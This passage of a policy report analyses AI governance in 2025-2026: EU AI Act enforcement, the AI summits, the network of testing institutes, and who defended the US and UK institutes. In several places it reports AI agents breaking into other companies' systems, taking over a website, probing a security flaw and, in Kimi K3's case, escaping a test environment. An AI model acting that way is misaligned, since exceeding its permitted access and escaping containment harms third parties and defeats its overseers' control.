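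These changes matter much less for the dangers that led governments to create safety institutes, such as AI helping someone make a virus. The changes affect systems like hiring tools, which can do a lot of harm if they are biased, but not harm of that kind. The duties that address catastrophic dangers applied on time, in the middle of the period when politicians cared least about those dangers.

### The AI Office starts to enforce

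The Commission set up the AI Office inside its digital department in early 2024 by its own decision. The Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, so a later Commission could reorganise the Office but would still need someone to do the Office's work.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 as enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The British institute had about three times that many technical staff. The Omnibus law requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The Office's operating money comes from a wider digital programme that ends in 2027, so it will have to compete for funding in the next long-term budget.

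On paper, the Act gives the Commission extensive powers, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists by article. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in Europe or make the developer withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

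The Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them from Mätzler's experience representing developers. Cornelißen put the number of recipients at more than thirty, mostly companies that had not yet been talking to the Office informally. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, a complaints form, and a way for companies that build on other firms' models to report a developer that breaks the rules.

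The Office soon had more serious questions to ask, about the incidents of that summer. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Office, but Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In two other incidents, in May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website as a message board and used RubyGems, a public store of software. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this and that the agents had done harmless tasks.

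Accounts differ over what OpenAI told the Commission. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quoted Regnier as confirming an incident report from OpenAI and suggested that the report concerned the website. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, found that OpenAI had reported neither the website nor RubyGems. The later account is more specific and probably right. The Act doesn't say clearly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and OpenAI seems to have interpreted the requirement narrowly.

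On 11 September Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also said the Act was "fully enforced", but the EU had postponed the high-risk requirements six weeks earlier.

The Commission went further in October, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, announced requests about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, one question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had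 judged the documents insufficient. The Commission's response shows the clearest advantage so far of a legal power over a voluntary agreement, because the American and British institutes could only have asked the companies again.

The investigation may still fail because of how the law is worded. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted to protect laboratories from paperwork, and in 2023 few of them imagined a model that could hack another company during a test. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption covers such testing. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. If so, the Act does not cover the stage of development at which some of the worst accidents of 2026 happened. By early December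 the Commission had not announced a fine or an order against any model developer.

### What the veto points did

Only the Commission can propose changes to the Act. Parliament must then agree, and so must at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Each of these steps is a veto point, where a change can be blocked.

The EU's veto points did not slow this revision much. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the Omnibus took a little over eight months. Veto points protect a law only if someone with a veto wants to use it, and by late 2025 the Commission, most governments and a large majority in Parliament all wanted the delay. They also had to hurry, because without agreement by August, companies would have faced requirements without standards for meeting them.

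Parliament and the Council changed the result. The Commission had wanted the new deadlines to depend on when standards were ready, with fixed dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the Council made those backstop dates the deadlines. The Commission had also proposed shifting the duty to train staff from companies to governments, and no longer requiring companies to list a system in a public register if they decide it is not high-risk. The final law keeps weaker versions of both requirements. These gains are modest, but a revision by decree would have included none of them.

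The slow legislative procedure seems to have protected the duties for general-purpose models more than the high-risk requirements. When the companies asked for a delay in July 2025, the model duties were a month from applying, too soon for any amendment to pass. The high-risk requirements were still thirteen months away, which left plenty of time to amend them. Once the model duties applied, developers had already signed the code and written their documents, so a later pause would have helped them less.

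This can't be the whole explanation, because in November the Commission could still have proposed postponing its enforcement powers and chose not to. It probably made that choice because the high-risk requirements apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, whereas the systemic-risk duties apply to a few developers, nearly all of them foreign. European companies that build on those developers' models benefit from the rules, because developers must tell them how the models work. The American pattern, in which safety rules burden powerful domestic companies, is weaker in Europe. Alarm over Mythos may have discouraged later attempts to loosen the model duties, but it came months after the Commission had left those duties out of its proposal.

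The same veto points now make the law hard to fix. Closing the testing gap would take a new proposal and another round of votes, while developers release new models every few months. This is the drift that Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts for rules that are hard to change. The drafters guarded against some of this drift by letting the Commission adjust the computing threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, but they did not let it change the exemption for testing.

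The veto points also don't force anyone to enforce the Act. The Commission decides whether to open a case against an American company, and it is a political body that also negotiates trade with Washington. A future Commission that had lost interest in AI risk could leave every article in place, keep the evaluation unit at 36 people and stop sending letters.

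## The AI summits, the network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report

The AI summits have a much weaker legal form than the EU's law. No treaty requires them, no permanent staff prepare them, and everything participants sign is voluntary. The Nuclear Security Summits had the same form, but the White House pursued the same goal at all four. The AI summits have moved from host to host, and each host has chosen its own subject.

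### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak named the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and held it at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He wanted it to focus on the most capable models, especially the dangers of misuse and loss of control. He invited China over the objections of some Conservatives.

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration also covers bias, privacy and help for poorer countries. It committed governments to very little beyond supporting research, developing their own policies and meeting again in 2024.

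On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went further and agreed with ten companies to work together on testing new models, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. Five months later, Politico found that three of the four main developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). In May the institute's chair replied, in its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024), that it had tested one frontier model before release and that the leading companies were engaging. Both accounts could be true, but testing one model in six months was a slow start.

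South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. Its three priorities were safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the subject had begun to widen within six months. Yet ministers in Seoul went into more detail about severe risk than those at any other summit. In a statement reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU said a model could be severely dangerous if it could help "non-state actors" to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless someone reduces them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

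China signed neither this statement nor a shorter declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says that China did not rule out coming back. China signed again in Paris.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Macron wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could compete, and he announced €109 billion in investment for AI in France. The participants' final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists six priorities, including access to AI, jobs, the environment and fair competition. One three-sentence paragraph deals with safety. In it, the signatories praised the first two summits, noted the promises companies had made there, and undertook to keep working on "information integrity" and transparency. They did not mention weapons or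 loss of control. The statement also omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, although France had joined that plan nine months earlier.

The word "safety" occurs 12 times in the Bletchley declaration and four times in the Paris statement, where one of the four is in the name of Sunak's summit. The Paris text is shorter, but not by enough to explain the difference.

Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not. Their reasons were almost opposite. JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while a British spokesperson said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington.

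India called the fourth meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Three months earlier, Narendra Modi had asked the G20 for a global compact on AI based on principles such as human oversight and "safety-by-design", with strict limits on its use for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. His proposal contained more about safety than the whole Paris statement. But India focused its own summit on development: cheaper computing power, local languages, health, farming and work. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes.

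Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still sign the declaration because it was voluntary and committed signatories to very little. Companies, which had promised in Seoul not to build models whose risks they could not control, made new promises in New Delhi to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

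| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official title** | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| **Host's main interest** | Dangers of frontier models | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Investment and AI in the public interest | Development and access |
| **Countries behind the widest text** | 28 | 27 | 58 | Nearly 90, counting organisations |
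| **Notable absences** | None | China | United States, Britain | None |
| **Severe risk in the text** | A central paragraph on catastrophic harm | Weapons, loss of control and a plan for thresholds | None by name | None by name |

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Did wider participation push safety out?

Safety advocates complain that governments created the summits to deal with dangers no country can handle alone, then devoted them to subjects that other bodies already covered. One commentator called the Paris meeting the "AI Anti-Safety Summit".

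The hosts can reasonably reply that the agenda had to grow to attract more participants. Most countries have no frontier developer. Their governments worry that AI will work badly in their languages, take their citizens' jobs or never reach them, and they have little reason to keep attending a conference about hypothetical failures of American products. These countries may also matter to safety one day, because if only a dozen countries accept a rule, developers can move to many others.

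This explains why the summits took on new subjects, but not why they dropped the original one. The Bletchley summit included Kenya, Indonesia, Rwanda and Chile and still covered catastrophic harm, and a longer Paris statement could have kept a paragraph on it.

The G7 moved away from AI safety as the summits did, and new members cannot explain its shift because its membership did not change. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, follows what these seven rich democracies wrote about AI from 2016 onwards. Their early texts were mostly enthusiastic. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, they agreed on a code of conduct that asked developers to test, among other things, whether models could replicate themselves. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, their texts covered both risks and benefits. In 2025, under Canada's, the leaders'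 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". The main concerns in it were the strain on power grids and the danger of being left behind.

Kraus attributes much of this to Donald Trump, whose government was hostile to anything that sounded like foreign regulation of American companies. But France had begun to change its position in 2023, when it opposed EU rules for general-purpose models similar to rules it had proposed about eighteen months earlier. It wanted to protect Mistral, a start-up co-founded by Macron's former digital minister.

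Rotating hosts made such changes easy. A French president with a promising start-up to protect could make the meeting about investment without having to persuade the British, and India could then make it about development. The rotation probably also kept the series going, because a government that chooses the subject has a reason to pay for the meeting. By the definitions used for the institutes, the summits were redirected, since they grew in size but did less of their original task.

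### What companies did with their Seoul promises

Sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's announcement. Four more had joined by early 2025. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable, and publish a framework explaining this before the Paris summit. Each also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

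The deadline had some effect even though France had lost interest in the subject. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days before the Paris meeting, much as governments used to hurry to finish their pledges before a nuclear summit. But by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, only twelve of the twenty companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), a comparison by an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written about AI on its own devices, but neither document met the commitment. The governments in Paris had only noted the commitments, and no company is known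 to have faced consequences for ignoring them.

The published frameworks often leave out the hardest promise, which is to stop development. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. So of the twenty companies that had promised to stop if necessary, eight had set out when they would stop development.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and the standard is demanding for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every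 criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have promised far more just by copying their rivals.

The frameworks' vague wording makes it hard to hold companies to them. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and few make clear who has the final say. Several companies judge their risk relative to competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

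Anthropic is the most interesting case because its framework scored best. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may be a sign of care, since frameworks go out of date, but in the first version of 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that one company's pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. That may well be true, but the Seoul commitments contained no such exception.

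Publishing a framework is also a poor indicator of how safely a company behaves. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gave failing grades to three companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). One of them, xAI, had published a framework under the Seoul commitments, while Mistral, which came last, had not.

The commitments mattered more as a model for legislation. California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, and the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to give one to the AI Office. Once companies had written these documents, legislators could require them without designing anything new or facing claims that it was impossible. Mistral ignored its promise for years without consequence, but what it promised is now a legal duty in the EU, its home market, at least for its largest models.

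### The network of institutes

The leaders in Seoul also agreed to link their new AI institutes. The UK government said in its announcement that members would share information about models and their risks, monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", and make their testing methods compatible. According to the Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the network started work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Trump had won the US presidential election sixteen days earlier. The network's members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair. China and India are not members.

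Members tested models together three times in the first eight months. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same tests on one of Meta's models to see whether their results would match. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third examined AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

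The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not named as a participant in the second. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants in the third, every member except the United States. The network therefore lost its chair's technical help within months but continued joint testing.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo noted in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (2025) that the network was following a trend of dropping the word. Britain became coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers described the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, which would help the public trust AI and so adopt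 it. The new name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, since its own institute belongs to the American measurement agency, though this is a guess about motives. The United States did stay, at least formally.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside testers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out the most a model can do. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on an unsettled question. The Canadians argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible and hold back only sensitive details, such as the contents of tests on biological weapons. A month earlier, officials in Washington had told the American institute to stop publishing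 its reviews.

Britain, Singapore, Canada and France have been the most visible members of the network recently. Japan, Australia, Kenya, South Korea and the EU took part in the 2025 tests. The United States is still listed as a member but seems to prefer working with Britain alone, as it did on Kimi K3 in 2026.

The network easily passes Julia Gray's test for a living organisation, since it meets at least once a year and makes some progress. It has done best at making its members' testing methods more compatible. Its joint exercises and guidance do not amount to monitoring incidents. In July 2026, the month of the Seoul meeting, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. A working way to share news of incidents would have been very useful that summer.

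### The International AI Safety Report

The third product of the early summits is a review of the scientific evidence on AI risk. The governments at Bletchley agreed to commission it and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. They took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence. The British institute provides the secretariat, as it explained in its *Fourth progress report*.

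An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations involved. The first full edition followed in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Bengio's team published two shorter updates that autumn because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

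Governments have much less control over the International AI Safety Report than over the climate panel's reports. On the climate panel, diplomats approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for their governments to disown the result. For the AI report, governments nominate experts who comment on drafts, but the scientists decide what to write. This makes the report faster to produce and probably franker, but it also makes it easy for a government to withdraw its support, as the United States did when it declined to back the 2026 edition after backing the previous one.

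The second edition of the report is good evidence of its durability. The ministers in Seoul had only resolved to work on "future evidence-based reports", so nobody was obliged to produce another one. The second edition appeared late in the period of low attention, without the backing of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. By then the summits, the network and both the British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their names, but the report kept it. Peter Kyle also cited the report in 2025 to explain why the British institute would go on studying loss of control.

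The report's finances are less secure. It has no treaty behind it and, as far as is publicly known, no joint fund, so it depends on Britain continuing to provide the staff. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI, which has a firmer mandate and represents far more countries. But the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members, and an appointed panel of forty people from all regions may find it harder to write bluntly about the dangers of particular models. If Britain stopped supporting Bengio's report, governments could point to the UN panel as a replacement, even if it didn't do the same job.

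### Why the technical work kept going

The summits stopped working on severe risk in 2025, but the network and the report continued to work on it. One reason is that a summit needs the attention of presidents and prime ministers, which is scarce, whereas a joint test needs a few engineers whom governments already employ. Those engineers also have a professional reason to continue, because they want to know whether colleagues in other countries, such as Singapore, get the same results and can't easily find out any other way.

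The network also stopped scheduling its meetings around the summits. It met in San Diego during NeurIPS and in Seoul during the International Conference on Machine Learning, two large AI research conferences that take place every year regardless of political interest in AI. The Nuclear Security Summits left behind a similar arrangement, since the amended convention required meetings that continued after the summits ended.

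Technical work also attracts less opposition. Comparing test results places almost no burden on companies and binds no government, so an administration that rejects global governance can remain a listed participant. Among older international bodies, too, technical and scientific organisations have ended less often than security organisations. Kraus found the same pattern in the summer of 2025, when the efforts that had survived the retreat from safety included technical standards, joint testing, cooperation between two institutes and the scientific report. Kraus regarded these as exceptions, which was fair for governments as a whole, but they had much in common.

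These advantages also limit the network and the report. The network has no say over any model's release, which may be why it is tolerated, and a government can praise the report without acting on it. Both now depend heavily on Britain's institute, which coordinates the network and provides the report's staff. The institute is doing well, but a hostile British government could close it, which would also damage the network and the report.

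### The Manchester Compact

The second attention window reached international politics in the autumn of 2026, but the United States, which held the G20 presidency that year, was slow to respond. On 2 September, at a meeting in North Carolina, the G20 produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which promises that AI will "power a new era of industry". Its G20 supporters voluntarily adopted objectives such as apprenticeships and sharing advice on training workers.

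Less than three weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and possibly an international body to oversee them, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). On the same day, Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) described the British prime minister's hope to act as an honest broker. A new Paris text, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), followed in November, this time with "safety" in its title. Its signatories also stressed adoption and research, but wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage the risks alone.

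Burnham set out the British plan on 30 November. He warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree in 2027 on four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office listed. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine, and kept from people who would misuse it.

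Much of this repeats what governments and companies agreed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the circumstances are better. In 2023 the dangers were mostly predictions, and Sunak's testers had barely started. Burnham can now point to real break-ins, and his institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. California and the EU have also shown that governments can turn a voluntary framework into law.

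Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact would be hard to secure because it needs both the United States and China. The G20 normally works by consensus, and one large member can make a text vague by threatening not to sign. The United States has so far preferred texts that require little, like those from New Delhi and North Carolina, and prefers to let its own companies police themselves. China signed at Bletchley and Paris, but in 2025 it also proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai, and it may not want a British proposal to succeed first. The two countries began talks on AI in September, which offer some hope because anything they agreed would be much easier to bring into the compact.

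Other governments could also reasonably ask why Britain wants independent experts to check developers everywhere but has not given its own institute the right to check them.

Time may be the greatest problem. Attention to AI risk had faded about fourteen months after Bletchley. If it fades as quickly again, it will be fading just as the G20 leaders are due to sign in 2027. The presidency is then due to pass to South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and belongs to the network of institutes, so any unfinished work would at least go to a government that has done some of it before.

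## Who defended these institutions, and proposals to make them last

Neither the British nor the American institute could legally stop a government from closing it. A government might still hold back if enough people stood to lose from the closure and complained. Policy feedback theory predicts that some of these people would have complained already, especially in the United States, where the institute faced job cuts early in 2025 and an order to stop publishing reviews in June 2026.

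### Industry's letters

In 2024 companies and safety advocates asked Congress for the same things. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced an April letter in which more than 80 organisations, companies and universities supported NIST's full budget request for AI. In July, nearly 50 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the responsible committees to establish the institute in law. *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a third letter, sent in October, in which more than 60 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked for a law by the end of the year. The organisers feared that the institute would end if Trump kept his promise to revoke Biden's executive order.

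The July letter argued that many businesses were putting off using AI because they were unsure of the risks, and that voluntary standards would reassure them. It also presented NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage, and said little about catastrophe. Committees in both chambers had approved bills to authorise the institute, but neither bill became law.

A company risks very little by signing a letter to friendly committees. The job cuts threatened in February 2025 were a better test of support for the institute, and the first people to object were mostly those who already supported it. Jim Secreto, who had worked for Biden's commerce secretary, told Axios (2025) that even an administration that wanted a different policy should keep the technical staff. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2025) that closing the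 institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

On 10 March technology trade groups joined in with a letter to Howard Lutnick, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). They praised NIST's work on AI and pointed out that it had begun in Trump's first term. But a week earlier NIST had already dismissed 73 probationary employees, none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025). So the trade groups can't have saved the testers, though they may have discouraged further cuts. Their letter still fits the feedback theory, because groups with no particular commitment to AI safety defended the institute's parent agency when few politicians cared about AI risk.

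By April 2026 the coalition had shrunk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and its AI centre. The signatories included two universities, the software company Workday and a software trade association, but no frontier developer. The developers left the routine work of defending the budget to others, but they had not necessarily turned against the centre. OpenAI asked for more money for it six weeks later.

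The clearest case of users protecting an investment involved NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, which many companies follow when they use AI internally. In February 2026 trade groups for technology, banking, cars and cable television asked Lutnick not to change it, as Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reported. Lobbyists feared that officials would cut parts they considered "woke" after businesses had spent time and money on the guide. In Patashnik's account, this kind of investment makes a reform last. The institute's tests have far fewer direct users, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

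### What OpenAI wanted from a stronger institute

OpenAI has been the most persistent corporate supporter of the American institute. In March 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, including "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" through which AI companies could deal with the whole federal government. Companies that volunteered would get classified information about threats, easier access to government contracts, and protection from state laws on frontier models. Lehane complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

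In June 2026 OpenAI published a fuller plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company wanted Congress to make the institute permanent, fund it properly and let it pay competitive salaries. Once the institute had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. Anthropic published its own proposals the same month, and the two companies disagreed about what government testers should be able to do.

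| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The US institute before release, and certified outside assessors at regular intervals | Independent evaluators, perhaps replaced one day by a government agency |
| **Power over releases** | The institute recommends changes, and the developer decides | Government should have some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases |
| **If a required test is not done** | The developer may release the model if the institute misses its deadline | An agency might seek a ban on the developer's further releases |
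| **State laws** | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them only if it is very strict, and only in the areas it covers |

OpenAI had at least three possible motives, including free testing by experts. Lehane told Politico that the centre had the "sophisticated testing" needed, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by the American one. The American testers may have reported theirs privately. Even so, OpenAI was already getting free expert testing from Britain, so it probably wanted something more from Washington.

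Having a single federal contact probably mattered more to OpenAI. Trump's June order had given the National Security Agency a leading role in assessing models, and Lehane was unsure at what point the agency would scrutinize a model. OpenAI preferred to deal with civilian scientists who already knew its products.

The most common motive is protection from state rules. OpenAI asked for it in March 2025, again that October in a second submission by Lehane (2025), and in the 2026 plan. Khan (2026) complained in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the company had specified this protection in far more detail than the bodies that would measure risk and assess developers.

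Still, a company that wanted only protection from state AI laws had no need to support a testing body. The ten-year ban on such laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have given it that protection without any tests. OpenAI offered to accept compulsory testing, which could delay its products, but it firmly opposed needing permission to release them. Rozen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* that Sam Altman went to Washington that week to argue against such a requirement. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that could delay a release would have worried investors.

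### Two letters from Congress

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected less than three weeks after the news that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its reviews. In a letter to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had become a trusted resource for American developers. He also valued its public comparisons of American and Chinese models, because they had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's products and helped businesses avoid them. He accepted the National Security Agency's role and asked that the centre work beside it and publish "to the extent possible".

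Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he complained that the centre had no permanent director and that its latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under Trump's own AI Action Plan. Khanna also cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet that month.

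He asked four questions and wanted answers by 1 September. The first was about both directors' departures, the removal of documents about testing agreements, and the block on reports. The other three were about Chinese models.

Both men defended the centre mainly as a way to compete with China. Budd's point about helping researchers also applies to American models, but the only findings he specifically praised were about Chinese ones. Neither man argued in his letter that the American public needs to know how dangerous American models are. They may have focused on China because an administration that wants to beat China is more likely to listen to such arguments, but Budd used the same argument in public. In his press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he gave the purpose as keeping America's competitive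 edge.

Testing Chinese models has therefore given the centre defenders in both parties, which is valuable for such a small office. But the administration could do most of what they asked without publishing anything about American models, and the centre has come close to that since July. Khanna's request would also give the centre's few testers more work on propaganda, which has little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

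### Complaints in Westminster

Britain's institute has had funding and ministers' support, so fewer people have needed to defend it. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that researchers and politicians at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 called for the institute to be put on a statutory footing and for licences for advanced AI. The event was about the risks of superintelligence, so the speakers were probably already worried about AI. Ministers had avoided committing to such powers a year earlier, when few people were pressing them.

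The same day, Byrne (2026), chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, sent the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, an angry letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. Byrne wrote that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July for an inquiry into AI and work. The institute took almost two months to reply, then offered a date when members would be away at party conferences. Byrne said this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament and gave de Zoete eight days to respond.

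The delay has an innocent explanation, since Burnham had abolished the institute's department in July and the institute was also dealing with its own failed test. But the complaint shows that a committee outside the usual circle of AI specialists wanted the institute's evidence. Committees like this could defend the institute against a hostile minister, and it had kept one waiting all summer. A duty to report to Parliament would have made such a delay harder. It would also have given MPs regular experience of the institute's work, which might make more of them willing to defend it.

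### Staff, researchers and voters

Former staff know best what would be lost, but they can't campaign freely. The two former officials who told ABC News about the White House's growing control over the American centre insisted on anonymity because they feared repercussions for people still working there. Researchers have been more open. Carnegie Mellon University and the research groups EleutherAI and FAR.AI signed both the July 2024 and April 2026 letters.

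Grants could win more defenders, as they did for the National Endowment for the Arts, but an office with $10 million a year has little to give away. OpenAI's plan would let the institute fund universities and young testing organisations. This would spread its benefits to more congressional districts, but it would also give recipients a reason not to criticise the institute.

There is no good evidence that voters know these institutions exist. The Gallup, Navigator and Jain polls measured how worried people were about AI or how high they ranked it, and people can worry about AI without having heard of an office that tests it. The American institute has also had three names in three years. ABC News compared it with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Car buyers can use those results and know that the government produced them, so the results pass Pierson's tests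 of visibility and traceability. AI testers could publish something similar for each major model, but since June the American testers have had to keep their reviews of American models private.

### Do the companies change what they protect?

The American institute's strongest supporters are thus the companies it tests. They can help keep it open, but they may also influence what it becomes.

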